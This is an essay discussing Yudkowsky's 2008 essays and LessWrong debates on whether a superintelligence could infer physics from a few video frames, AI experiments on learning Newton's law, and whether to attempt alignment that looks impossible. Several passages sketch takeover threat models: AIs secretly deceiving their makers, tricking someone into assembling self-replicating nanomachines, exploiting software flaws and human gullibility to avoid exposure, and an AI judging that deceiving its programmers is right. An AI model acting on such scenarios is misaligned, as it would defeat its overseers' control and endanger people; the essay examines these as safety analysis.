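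The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because a machine that noticed it couldn't rule out the spaceship would have the clue Einstein took from his closed room. It would still lack most of the other clues.

The shape of a blade of grass depends on its weight and stiffness, and a picture shows neither. titotal then admitted that both pictures in the post were fakes. The apple came from a computer-generated video and the grass from a 3D graphics project, and neither program included Newton's gravity or Einstein's. No machine could have deduced the laws of physics from the way those objects moved or bent. A commenter answered that the pictures still carried some trace of the real world, because whoever modelled them had seen real apples and real grass. But information about what apples look like falls far short of a theory of gravity.

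### Listing, ranking and confirming

Much of the argument under the post was about what it means to "have" a hypothesis. A machine *lists* a hypothesis when it includes it among those it tracks. It *ranks* the hypothesis by estimating how probable it is compared with the others. It *confirms* the hypothesis when it finds evidence that the hypothesis predicts better than its rivals do.

Bayes' rule shows how these are related. For Einstein's theory *E* and Newton's theory *N*,

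*P*(*E* | video) / *P*(*N* | video) = [*P*(*E*) / *P*(*N*)] × [*P*(video | *E*) / *P*(video | *N*)].

The last fraction measures confirmation. Both theories predict the same three frames, so the fraction is effectively one and the video doesn't change the odds. titotal is therefore right that the video can't confirm general relativity, but it can't count against general relativity either. The ranking depends on how probable each theory was to begin with. Under Solomonoff induction, the theory that is shorter to state starts with the higher probability and would still have it after the video.

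One commenter suspected that general relativity was about as simple as Newton's theory, or even simpler. The commenter thought people find Newton's theory easier partly because of how they learn physics. titotal found this very hard to believe. Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and anyone programming a falling apple would use it, or just make the apple accelerate downwards at a constant rate.

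The commenter answered that a law can be short even when the program for calculating its results is long. Physicists regard the theory of the strong nuclear force as elegant, although nobody knows how to solve its equations on a computer in the general case. Solomonoff induction favours short descriptions, however slow they are to run. Einstein's central equation is also short:

*R*<sub>μν</sub> − ½*Rg*<sub>μν</sub> + Λ*g*<sub>μν</sub> = κ*T*<sub>μν</sub>

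The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy in them. As titotal pointed out, each symbol stands for a lot of mathematics. But Newton's law also relies on mathematics that its symbols don't show, including the geometry of flat space. The commenter suspected that titotal, in comparing the complexity of the two theories, was counting curved geometry but leaving out flat geometry.

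titotal agreed with a commenter that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, especially that the speed of light is the same for every observer. That fact had already led Einstein to special relativity, which general relativity naturally extends. A machine with only three frames would know none of this. The commenter accepted the point and said the three-frame claim might well be an overstatement and wasn't worth defending.

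This seems to me a fair place for the exchange to have stopped.

Einstein's theory ranks highly only for someone who already knows the laws of physics that *Einstein's Speed* gives as his starting point. But pure thought can still help. Another commenter mentioned that Leibniz objected to Newton's absolute space centuries before relativity, because an undetectable position makes a theory more complicated without improving its predictions.

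Several readers thought the light in the video was a better source of evidence than the apple's fall. A machine might work from highlights and shadows to the laws of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. titotal replied that a webcam records only three numbers for each point, through red, green and blue filters, and that nobody can rebuild a spectrum from those numbers. The commenter who had proposed using the apple's spectrum agreed that the task would be much harder without it.

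### Short theories that are hard to find

Another reader thought titotal was wrong to imagine a superintelligence as a clever physicist, and that it would be better to start from AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff induction to choose its actions. The reader guessed that the known laws of physics would probably fit in less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes.

But a theory has to predict what the camera records, and the laws of physics alone don't do that. It also needs what the commenters called bridge rules, which connect the laws to the pixels by way of a planet, a camera and an apple. Suppose the true laws take 500 bits and the bridge rules another 10,000. A cruder theory, in which red blobs slide down a grid, might need 2,000 bits for its laws and 3,000 for everything else. It would start out 2⁵⁵⁰⁰ times as probable as the true theory, even though its laws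 are longer. The true theory would overtake it only by predicting more than 5,500 bits of detail that the cruder one missed.

A detailed video could well contain that many. The reader who had brought up AIXI thought a gigabyte of video of an apple falling in a forest would plausibly be enough for AIXI. So the claim isn't absurd if the reasoner is ideal and the video is longer and richer than the one Yudkowsky described.

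Nobody can build the ideal reasoner, because Solomonoff induction is uncomputable. One participant had looked for papers reporting significant progress towards a practical version of AIXI and found none. The same person noted that an ordinary computer takes far too long to faithfully simulate even a modest quantum system, so a real machine would probably find rougher theories first. The AIXI enthusiast answered that the machine needn't simulate everything, because it could look for symmetries in the video and then search for simple laws that would produce them. Human physicists often work this way, but the theoretical limit on evidence doesn't settle whether a machine could search that cleverly.

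Encryption shows that data can contain enough information to identify an answer that would take far too long to compute. A short program can turn a 256-bit key into a stream of digits that looks random. A few hundred digits are enough in principle to identify the key, and Solomonoff induction would find it. A computer that tried a trillion keys a second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years to try them all. One that was 61 billion times faster, like the humans in Yudkowsky's story, would still need more than 10⁴⁶ years.

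### A message solved in two days

In June 2022 a LessWrong user set a contest to test whether limited minds could do anything like what the humans do in *That Alien Message*. The user posted a binary file with a cover story about a friend at NASA, and gave readers two weeks to work together to describe the process that had produced the file. The file had 134,080 bits, about a thirtieth as many as the first frame in the story.

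The program behind it kept a queue of numbers, starting with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5. At each step it checked the next two numbers. If both lay between −2 and 2, it used both and added three numbers to the end: their product plus one, the first minus the second, and the second minus the first. Otherwise it used only one number and added half of it. The organiser ran this for 1,000 steps and saved every number.

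Readers first noticed a pattern in the file that repeated every eight bytes. One of them, gjm, tried reading each group of eight as a number in the format that most computers use for decimals. The results all lay between about −4 and 4.2, and the first few were suspiciously tidy: 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, 0.65, 1.05. Pairs of opposite numbers, such as −1.15 and 1.15, kept appearing. A reader called harfe then saw that some numbers were half of earlier ones and worked out the remaining rule. Two days after the readers had started, harfe posted a short program that reproduced the file exactly.

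The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but admitted that the puzzle was too easy. The file used a familiar format, had no noise, and contained every number the program had produced, whereas a camera records only a small part of what is going on. The solvers also knew a lot about how people store numbers in computers, which an alien would not.

A sceptic in a related discussion argued more generally that a file from an unknown device may not show what units its data is in. A column of pressure readings, for example, could be in kilopascals or pounds per square inch. Engineers who decode unknown formats usually get round this kind of problem by changing something, such as a name or a date, and seeing which bytes change. One well-chosen experiment could settle a question that more data of the same type might never resolve.

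Harder puzzles have gone less well. DePaulis reported in *A Sign in Space Message Decoded* that a mock alien message went unsolved for more than a year, until a father and daughter decoded it in June 2024. The message was a simple image of five amino acids. After the 2022 contest, the LessWrong post *Challenge* presented a file generated by another short program. The program used only basic operations but took nearly ten minutes to run. The puzzle's creator would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it, and meant it partly to show how bad people are at finding even fairly simple programs. The comments contain advice on designing better puzzles, but no solution.

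### Do machines that predict orbits find Newton's law?

Planets are a fairer test than apples because their orbits reveal how gravity changes with distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. The model had 109 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, and was trained only to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in solar systems it had not seen.

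The researchers then checked whether the model had learnt anything like Newton's law. They gave it the true gravitational force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our own solar system and trained it to fill in the rest, but its answers were poor. They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers followed. The search produced a different nonsensical law for each of five samples. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a planet's mass. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

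They also tested three chatbots, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, but wasn't told what those ten numbers measured. Most of their guesses for the numbers at the other positions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

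In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated labels, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together in space. It never learnt this accurately, so it couldn't have found a law that depends on distance. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from small errors.

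The network's method then depended on how many past positions it was given. With the last 100, it made its predictions by fitting an ellipse, much as Kepler had. When it had only the last two, it computed the force instead, and its internal activity matched the true gravitational force with an *R*² of about 0.999 (where 1 is a perfect match), compared with about 0.9 for the longer window.

Two past positions and the next one make three frames, so Yudkowsky was right that a law of motion can be visible in so few. But the network had to train on many orbits to learn the law, and the researchers chose a window of two positions because they already knew that two are enough under Newton's law. The network never produced an equation. The researchers looked for force inside it, which they could do only because they already knew about force.

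The network that fitted ellipses was better at predicting orbits far ahead, because noise affected it less. Training a machine to predict therefore doesn't necessarily lead it to the underlying law. Solomonoff induction would favour a short law that covered every case, but ordinary training can produce whatever predicts well in the cases it covers. Liu and colleagues suggest the difference would show in unfamiliar situations, where a fitted curve is no longer reliable.

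The two experiments show that a machine can be excellent at prediction and still miss the law, even with vastly more data than Newton, who had one solar system to study. Neither shows what a superintelligence could do. Specialised programs had already recovered physical laws from data when their designers built in suitable assumptions, such as symmetry.

### Physics from old books

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that comes closer to what Einstein did. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew before 1905, give it the puzzling experimental results of the time, and see whether it comes up with special relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that they have to train a new model on old text because telling a modern one to pretend that it is 1905 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

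An independent researcher, Michael Hla, tried something similar with physics from before 1900. According to the website AI Productivity, Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old books and newspapers, filtering out any mention of Einstein, relativity or quantum mechanics. Hla then trained it further on about 2,600 physics texts by Newton, Faraday, Maxwell and others, and on some 53,000 examples of how to answer questions. When given descriptions of the experiments that had led to modern physics, the model occasionally came close to the right idea. One answer included the conclusion that light must come in separate pieces, as quantum theory holds, but the model also produced explanations that compared particles to steam engines and rivers.

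Those flashes are interesting but hard to interpret. Hla chose which experiments to describe, and realising which results mattered was a large part of the original discovery. But the model was tiny by current standards, so its confusion doesn't show that a better one would fail. A much better one may be hard to build from old text alone, because the amount of old text is limited. Talkie, one of the largest models of this type, has 13 billion parameters and learnt from 260 billion tokens published before 1930.

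*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how well several such models predict text from after their cutoff dates. It counts the bits needed to encode each byte of text with the model's help, so lower is better. The count rises by 41% for Talkie, from 1.14 before the cutoff to 1.61 after it, and by 30% for a model with a 1913 cutoff. The increase should be smaller for a model that could predict later discoveries, but much of it presumably comes from new names, events and turns of phrase that nobody could have deduced.

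These models are also poor examples of learning from little data. At 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, a person would need more than 4,000 years to read the text Talkie was trained on. The comparison is rough, since people also learn by seeing, touching and doing things. Still, current models get their general knowledge from far more text than any human reads, the opposite of the falling-apple example. Once trained, they can often pick up a new task from a few examples, but they draw on their earlier training to do so.

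Zahavy (2026), of Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that language models have a more basic problem than a shortage of data. They are good at finding patterns and are rapidly mastering proof, but they lack a way to make the leap from observations to a new explanation. The paper's main example is general relativity, because Einstein had too few observations to get the theory by compressing them. Yudkowsky would probably answer that Einstein was compressing the other laws of physics. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, so the problem doesn't seem to be a general lack of originality. But physicists may need a measurement that nobody has taken, whereas mathematicians can work from axioms they already have.

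### An AI that starts with the library

titotal acknowledged that no real AGI would be anywhere near as short of information as the one with the apple. Builders train language models on a large share of everything people have written, including textbooks on physics, psychology and computer security, and accounts of how fraudsters win their victims' trust. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans have to work out their makers' psychology from pictures of tentacles. A model trained on human writing can read about its makers' psychology directly. The danger argument needs a machine that understands people well enough to outwit them, and it doesn't matter whether the machine deduced this understanding or read it.

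Scarce evidence matters more at the end of the story. The humans read their makers' physics papers, solve the equivalent of protein folding, and trick somebody into mixing vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into microscopic machines, which build better ones, and the makers never suspect anything. All of this works on the first attempt, based on calculation and other people's experiments. If titotal is right, a plan involving unfamiliar chemistry would usually need new measurements. An AI would have to make them or persuade someone else to, which would take time and might expose it. It could avoid this by choosing a plan that relied on well-documented things, such as software flaws and human gullibility.

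A few frames aren't enough to reveal everything, so limiting what an AI can learn can be a safeguard. A model that had read nothing published after 1930 could not deduce the details of today's computer networks, however well it reasoned, because many of those details depend on arbitrary choices that engineers made later. Builders would have to leave the information out from the start, since they can't reliably make a trained model forget it. They would also have to give up much of what makes these models useful, and the leading AI companies have instead given their models large amounts of information.

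## Why attempt alignment if it looked impossible?

In three essays on consecutive days in October 2008, Yudkowsky argued that somebody had to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, although he could not see how to do it. The obvious advice is never to build one if it could outwit its makers and nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. *On Doing the Impossible* discusses what people mean by "impossible", *Make an Extraordinary Effort* the kind of effort such problems need, and *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* aiming for a result that one has no idea how to reach.

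### Two meanings of "impossible"

Sometimes people call a thing impossible because they have proved, from stated assumptions, that nobody can do it. We understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them will make a perpetual motion machine, so anyone still trying to build one should stop. Much more often, people mean that they can't see a way to do it. Yudkowsky realised that he had only ever used the word in this second sense, and he didn't think that failing to see a way was a reason to stop.

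Many problems look impossible to someone new to a subject because they can't think of a method for solving them. After a year or two of work, they may understand the subject better and find the same problems merely difficult. But people seldom work on problems that look impossible, so few reach that point.

A reader called bfinn later suggested public-key encryption as an example. Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to have to agree on a secret key in advance. It seemed obvious that an eavesdropper who knew exactly how they encoded their messages could also decode them. In the 1970s researchers got around this by having the recipient publish one key for encoding messages and keep a different one private for decoding them. Working out the private key from the public one would take far too long.

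Yudkowsky's two meanings of "impossible" leave out things that can't be done but haven't yet been proved impossible. David Hilbert spent years trying to put mathematics on a provably secure foundation, until Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Hilbert's programme could not succeed in the form he wanted. Before then, Hilbert had no proof that he should stop. The lack of an impossibility proof is therefore a reason not to give up yet, but it isn't evidence that a solution exists.

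Nobody has proved that Friendly AI is impossible. In 2006 Yudkowsky described what such a proof might show, for example that no AI could rewrite itself many times while keeping the total risk of a fault in its decision-making known and low. In 2008 he wrote of Friendly AI, "It's not truly impossible; I can see that much", but he didn't explain why. He was much less sure whether humans, or he himself, could do it.

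Yudkowsky's evidence that problems that look impossible become easier came mostly from his own career. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem in AI. This is weak evidence, because he was judging how hard the problems looked and hadn't yet solved the main ones. A problem can also look easier because someone has overlooked the hard part, as he had done with his 1997 design. The whole task also grew, because each problem that stopped looking impossible became one more thing to do. If he had known at the start that he needed a provably correct Friendly AI, he "probably would have burst into flames".

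### Nobody matches the problem to the solver

As a young man, Yudkowsky dropped problems from his plans when he thought they were impossible. He later found this absurd: "Nature doesn't care what you can't do when It's writing your project requirements". A bridge must bear its traffic whether or not its builders know how to make steel. If a safe superintelligence requires a precise theory of intelligence, any superintelligence built by a team that leaves the theory out of its plan because it can't produce one won't be safe.

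In a neutral universe, a problem may therefore be easier than people fear or far beyond them.

Yudkowsky did not quite keep to this himself. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort*, he suggests that humanity's survival depends on whether six billion people can produce a few who will do something at least slightly out of the ordinary. He finds "a kind of awful justice" in that, though he adds that most of nature's challenges have no such justice. But his argument doesn't show that a few such people would be enough.

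### The danger and the protection

Yudkowsky had two reasons to work on alignment beyond its importance and the chance that it could be solved. He expected somebody to build an AGI sooner or later, whatever he did. And although he feared superintelligence more than anything else, he expected a Friendly one to make the universe itself less dangerous, which he thought nothing else could do. People would use its help to build the guardrails and padding that he hoped for at the end of *Beyond the Reach of God*.

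Suppose that, without a superintelligence, humanity would face a 10% risk of extinction every century (nobody knows the real figure). Its chance of surviving for five thousand years would be about 0.5%. Building a Friendly superintelligence that permanently removed the risk would replace these repeated gambles with a single one. That gamble might be worth taking even at fairly poor odds, if there were no other way to reduce the risk.

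The same figures also support waiting. A century's delay would reduce humanity's chance of still existing to nine-tenths of what it was. If builders had a 50% chance of getting the machine right today, waiting a century would be worthwhile if the extra research raised that chance above 56%. The hope of protection is therefore a reason to solve the problem eventually, but any reason to hurry has to come from rivals or from the people dying in the meantime.

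Superintelligence was also probably not the only hope. A commenter, IL, thought that if the work would take decades, it might be better to invest in making people more intelligent, perhaps with better drugs. Ian C. agreed and compared the problem to sending a slow ship to a distant star. A faster ship launched ten years later might overtake it, just as cleverer people might solve in a few years what would take researchers at the time a lifetime. He acknowledged that nobody knew how fast human abilities would improve, and that the star might be close.

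### From trying harder to intending to win

Yudkowsky ranks four ways of tackling a hard problem. The mildest is to keep getting better at it, which he calls *tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger". The second is *isshokenmei*, a desperate effort, as if one's life were at stake. The third is an extraordinary effort, which means doing things one was never trained to do. The highest is what he calls shutting up and doing the impossible.

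Steady improvement usually takes several attempts, but "sometimes a single failure isn't acceptable". A desperate effort will help somebody lift a heavier weight than usual, but to lift a truck they need an idea. An original idea may not work either. Yudkowsky imagines somebody who brainstorms for five minutes, comes up with wacky suggestions, sees that none of them is good enough and says "Oh well". This person has made an extraordinary effort and still hasn't solved the problem.

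At the highest level, the person therefore aims to solve the problem, and no amount of effort counts as a substitute. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a role-played game of persuasion, which he had won three times and lost twice.

He warns that people find this state of mind uncomfortable and look for ways out of it. They may accept a poor solution, persuade themselves that they are bound to succeed, or settle for having done their best. He advises keeping in mind the reasons the problem seems impossible, because people who forget them will accept an answer that doesn't address them. He also thought that anyone who could say exactly why a thing was impossible was often close to a solution. Public-key encryption is a fairly good example. The obstacle was that anyone who could encode a message could also decode it, and the solution was to separate the two abilities.

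This attitude made him suspicious of easy proposals for Friendly AI. People suggested, for instance, building a community of AIs that would be Friendly as a whole even if no single member was trustworthy. Yudkowsky wrote that describing the flaws in each suggestion would be a long story, but that a solution involving only ordinary effort was unlikely to work on a problem this hard. That is a reasonable way to decide what to read first, but a proposal isn't wrong because it is easy. One reader pointed out that the Wright brothers succeeded with a clever shortcut. (They could also crash a glider, mend it and try again.)

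A person can intend to solve a problem without believing they will, just as a good goalkeeper means to save every penalty kick but fails to stop most of them. But the intention is harder to sustain as the odds get worse, and Yudkowsky says that people who believe they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. He also forbids them to raise their estimate of their chances even slightly to feel better. His advice therefore suits people who are honestly unsure, but he doesn't tell those with good reason to expect failure how to keep going.

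### Can a Bayesian refuse to give a probability?

When people asked Yudkowsky how likely he or anyone else was to build a Friendly AI, he said he didn't know how to answer. His chances seemed to depend heavily on his own choices and on things he knew nothing about, so he had only "a wildly unstable probability estimate". He suggested that someone in this position might even be justified in not using probabilities.

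This is an odd thing for an advocate of Bayesian reasoning to write. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, the lesson of his 2006 post on the phrase "I don't know" was that people can say it for practical reasons, but should rationally have a probability distribution.

An unstable estimate is still an estimate. Suppose somebody thinks that Friendly AI is either a manageable problem, which they would have a 50% chance of solving, or a dreadful one, which they would have a 1% chance of solving. If they think these equally likely, their chance of success is

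0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 1% = 25.5%.

The 25.5% estimate is very unstable, because a single discovery might move it close to 50% or close to 1%. But until they make that discovery, 25.5% is the right number to use when deciding what to do.

Yudkowsky's point about his own choices is better. People deciding whether to work hard on a problem should start from their chances of success if they do and if they don't, not from a prediction of which they will choose. If the chances are 5% and 0.1%, "What are the odds?" has no useful answer until they have decided. But these are still probabilities, and Yudkowsky wouldn't give one even for someone who had already set out fully intending to succeed.

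Refusing to give a probability is inconsistent with Bayesian reasoning in theory, but it is easier to defend as a remark about human beings. An ideal reasoner would have a probability for everything, but people can't always put a number on what they feel, and a made-up number might mislead them more than it helps. Yudkowsky also worried that people would find a definite chance comforting, since someone who only hopes for a 5% chance can relax once they have it. In *Challenging the Difficult*, Yudkowsky (2017) collected these essays with a note that hard problems make "demands that go beyond epistemic rationality", or beyond having accurate beliefs. But a person can meet those demands and still have accurate beliefs, including one about the odds.

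He couldn't avoid the question entirely, because his choice of career depended on it. If his chance of success was one in a trillion, he would have done better to campaign against building AGI or to work on human intelligence. One commenter suggested that when we can learn so little from the details of a problem, we should look at how often similar efforts have succeeded. That is sensible, but the result depends on which efforts we count as similar, since Friendly AI looks much more hopeful when compared with the invention of the aeroplane than with perpetual motion.

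### Leaving hard problems alone

Phil Goetz thought the history of science was evidence against working on impossible problems. In a comment on *On Doing the Impossible*, he wrote that philosophers had worked on such problems for thousands of years, and that science began when some of them gave up and turned to problems they had some chance of solving. He said this eventually solved most of the impossible problems too.

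Goetz's history is rough, but his point is good. Philosophers argued for centuries about what matter was made of, and the answer came largely from chemists who weighed things. Richard Hamming, whom Yudkowsky cites as an authority, also partly supports Goetz. *On Doing the Impossible* tells how Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to ask other scientists what the important problems in their field were and why they weren't working on them. But in his 1986 lecture *You and Your Research*, Hamming explained that great consequences don't make a problem important unless there is also a reasonable way to attack it, so he didn't count time travel or antigravity.

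Another commenter, Eric Falkenstein, saw a drawback to this approach: popular economists were enjoying small puzzles, such as why sumo wrestlers cheat, while nobody understood business cycles or growth. He still thought this was better than struggling in vain with the harder problems. A reader called frelkins replied that small puzzles can lead to large discoveries. Christiaan Huygens noticed that the pendulums of his clocks always came to swing in opposite directions, and scientists have since found the same kind of coupling in lasers and fireflies.

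The best answer to Goetz is that his method takes an unpredictable amount of time. People could wait two thousand years to learn the nature of matter because nothing terrible happened while they worked on other things. If Yudkowsky was right that somebody would build a superintelligence before long, Friendly AI researchers could not wait for a lucky discovery in another field. But a deadline doesn't make working on the problem directly more likely to succeed. It may be that neither method works in time, in which case the best remaining plan is to delay superintelligence.

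### Practising with a foam sword

A commenter on *Make an Extraordinary Effort* saw a conflict between that essay and the need to get Friendly AI perfectly right on the first try, because extraordinary efforts are risky. Yudkowsky warned that someone who strains to lift a truck may tear a muscle, but someone who tries a creative way of lifting it may blow up the truck and the bystanders. The commenter asked whether people should accept some risk now or be slow and careful, and whether anybody could become "a master of the blade without beginning to cut".

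One reply was that an expected utility calculation would settle whether to try, which is true but not much help without the probabilities. A better reply was that if a single slip with a sword would almost certainly take off your leg, you should practise with a foam toy until you had mastered it.

This removes much of the conflict. People can be as daring as they like with theories, proofs and small programs, and still refuse to launch a superintelligence until they know it is safe. How much of the risk this removes depends on how closely the small programs resemble a superintelligence, because a method that works on a harmless AI may fail on one that can deceive its makers.

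### Means that desperate people should not use

Telling people to abandon ordinary methods because everyone's life is at stake could encourage some of them to do terrible things. Within two weeks, Yudkowsky had published several essays on why they shouldn't. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, posted on 14 October, begins with revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, but who become corrupt themselves after taking power. Yudkowsky suggests that humans evolved this pattern because the ancestors who followed it left more descendants. If so, a person's feeling that seizing power would be best for everyone is poor evidence that it would be. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

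The argument is Bayesian. Suppose that breaking the rules to take power would benefit everybody in one case out of a thousand, and that people recognise 90% of those cases but wrongly see a benefit in 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 cases, they will correctly see a benefit in 90 and wrongly see one in 4,995. When someone thinks they should take power for the common good, the chance that they are right is therefore less than 2%, so a flat rule against doing so will do better than their judgement.

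Philosophers ask whether it would be right to push one innocent person in front of a train to save five. Yudkowsky replied that a human could never be as certain of the facts as the question requires, then admitted that this was a dodge, because people are sometimes forced to make such choices. He thought the rule against pushing applied only to humans, and that a Friendly AI might be right to push. Power wouldn't corrupt it, he argued, because that tendency comes from particular human genes. This reasoning made sense for a machine whose designers wrote its goals from scratch, but it is less reassuring for today's language models, which learn from human writing and could pick up human excuses from it.

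In *Ethical Injunctions*, posted six days later, he also calls some acts black swan bets, meaning that they seem to work for a while, then go badly wrong for a reason the person never considered. When some people told him to lie about the intelligence explosion to win more support for his work, he thought they had no idea of the risks, since one lie needs others to protect it. He criticized self-deception even more strongly, because people who have fooled themselves can't see what they are risking. That fits his insistence that nobody should inflate their chances of solving an impossible problem.

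Yudkowsky argues that a person who knows about corrupted hardware and black swans still shouldn't rob the bank just because a calculation that includes them favors it, since the new calculation runs on the same hardware. He wanted a similar safeguard in an unfinished AI. If it ever decided that deceiving its programmers was right, it should shut itself down without reconsidering, because the decision would probably mean its goals had gone wrong. He didn't yet know how to make this work mathematically.

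Yudkowsky didn't make the rules absolute. In the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry to keep its cargo of heavy water from the German atomic programme. A watchman had found them on board and let them stay, believing they were running from the Gestapo, and they didn't warn him. Eighteen people died, and Germany very probably wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but Yudkowsky couldn't bring himself to condemn the saboteurs.

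These warnings also apply to his own plan. In *Make an Extraordinary Effort* he writes that he tends to think in terms of a privately funded "brain in a box in a basement". A small group that builds a superintelligence for everyone's good, without asking anyone, is taking more power than any revolutionary has. He forbids people to cheat their way to power. A private project need not cheat, but its members would have just as much reason to distrust their belief that they should be the ones to build a superintelligence.

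Yudkowsky has since added a more practical argument. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he writes that attacking AI companies or researchers would not stop superintelligence, because others would take their place and buy the same chips. Desperation doesn't change that, just as "killing puppies doesn't cure cancer" however sick one's child is. This argument holds even for someone who fully trusts their own moral judgement.

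### What became of the attempt

The institute worked on the mathematics of safe AI for more than a decade after these essays. At the end of 2020 it announced that it was winding down research it had begun in 2017, because Yudkowsky and Nate Soares no longer had enough hope in it.

Yudkowsky published the post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy* on April Fools' Day 2022, but its pessimism was real. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, and that people should help humanity die with a little more dignity. Lawfare noted in 2025 that his outlook had not changed.

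He measured dignity in bits, with one bit for each doubling of humanity's odds of survival. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about one bit, as is raising it from 20% to 33%. In 2008 Vladimir Nesov had dismissed late safety work by comparing it to finding ten more digits of a binary key when forty are still missing. Each digit found doubles the chance of guessing the key, so those ten would be worth ten bits on the 2022 scale.

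The new goal seems designed for people who expect to fail, whom the 2008 advice left out. They can intend to improve the odds even if they can't easily intend to win. It is still a retreat from *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, in which Yudkowsky insisted that the goal was to succeed rather than to do better.

In *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022, Yudkowsky argued that people were not on course to solve alignment in time and on the first critical try. He did not conclude that it was impossible in principle. He had always used the word "impossible" to express doubt about people's ability to solve the problem as well as about the problem itself, and by 2022 his doubt was about people's ability.

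In its January 2024 strategy update, the institute put policy and public communication ahead of technical research and set out to persuade governments to agree to stop progress towards superintelligence. By 2025 Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide shutdown. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, he dismissed safety testing and research into models' internal workings as meaningless, and talk of "safe labs" as a distraction. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he mentions a draft treaty under which countries would gather the expensive chips that large AIs need into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

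Yudkowsky's later support for a worldwide ban was another change of mind. In a 2016 interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said he couldn't see how any reasonable law would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers. But inspectors are more likely to find a huge data centre than an AI running in a basement. A worldwide ban still looks impossible to many people, but only in the sense that they can't see how to bring it about.

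So Yudkowsky gave up on one apparently impossible task and took on another. His earlier essays allow for this. *On Doing the Impossible* calls knowing when to lose hope "an important skill in life". *Make an Extraordinary Effort* criticizes people who thought Friendly AI was futile because companies or armies would build the first AIs, and never considered trying to change that. But the essays give no way to tell when to lose hope. Someone who followed them could work on a hopeless problem for a lifetime, always feeling that the answer might be a year or two away.

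The institute's failure doesn't show that alignment was hopeless, since the institute was one small group with a particular approach, and many other researchers are still working on the problem. But the failure counts against the idea that talented people who refuse to give up will probably find a way. The institute's researchers were talented and worked on the problem for years, and by their own account it did not come to look easier.

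### Mathematicians' hard problems and the cost of a wrong answer

In 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had long failed to solve.

These results support Yudkowsky's point that "I can't see any way to do that" is a poor reason to give up, but only partly, because few mathematicians had called the problems impossible.

Mathematics also has examples of the case he left out. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four fifth powers of positive whole numbers never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin reported that a computer search had found four that do:

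27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Everyone who had tried to prove the conjecture was attempting something that really was impossible, and they didn't know it.

Mathematicians lose only time and computing power when a proof fails, and they can try again, so the AI results don't show that people could align a superintelligence on the first try. Lander and Parkin's computer tried a great many combinations that didn't work before it found one that did. People couldn't search for a way to align a superintelligence like this if the first wrong answer killed everyone.

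Mathematicians can also tell when they have succeeded. Anyone with a calculator can check Lander and Parkin's numbers in a minute or two, and a computer can check a formal proof no matter who or what wrote it. This could help with the part of alignment that Yudkowsky hoped to do as mathematics. Researchers could let an AI make thousands of failed attempts to prove that a design keeps its goals, then use the one proof that passed. But the proof would depend on its assumptions about the goals and the machine, and the researchers might not discover a mistake in those assumptions until they switched the machine on.

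Yudkowsky now treats the number of attempts as central to whether a project is feasible. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he writes that programmers would achieve far less if they could run the compiler only once. The heading of the essay's last part, as listed by the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*, gives the secret of competent engineers in fields with this limit as "only trying projects so incredibly straightforward as to be actually possible". Phil Goetz recommended much the same thing in 2008.

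## Is the first-try claim a fact about reality or a claim about AI?

The first-try claim is partly a fact about reality and partly a claim about AI. The fact, which isn't specific to AI, is that people can meet a problem that is too hard for them, and failing may leave nobody to try again. The claim about AI is that building the first superintelligence is such a problem. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote mostly about the general fact, and he has gone on explaining the single try with examples from outside AI, so readers can easily conclude that the general fact proves the claim about AI.

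### How the 2008 essays put it

In *Beyond the Reach of God*, the passage about the doomed twelfth-century peasant moves from people to planets without mentioning machines. Yudkowsky later describes our world as one "where challenges are not calibrated to your skills". His advice to think hard about nature's neutrality is for anyone who plans to face any deadly challenge of that sort.

Even the phrase closest to the first-try claim, "a challenge where death is the price of a single failure", comes from a passage about what a superintelligence could do for people once they had one, not about building it. Yudkowsky writes that a mind that could think "a trillion thoughts without a misstep" would not find such a challenge intimidating. He turns to the job of building that mind only afterwards, and calls that an adult challenge too.

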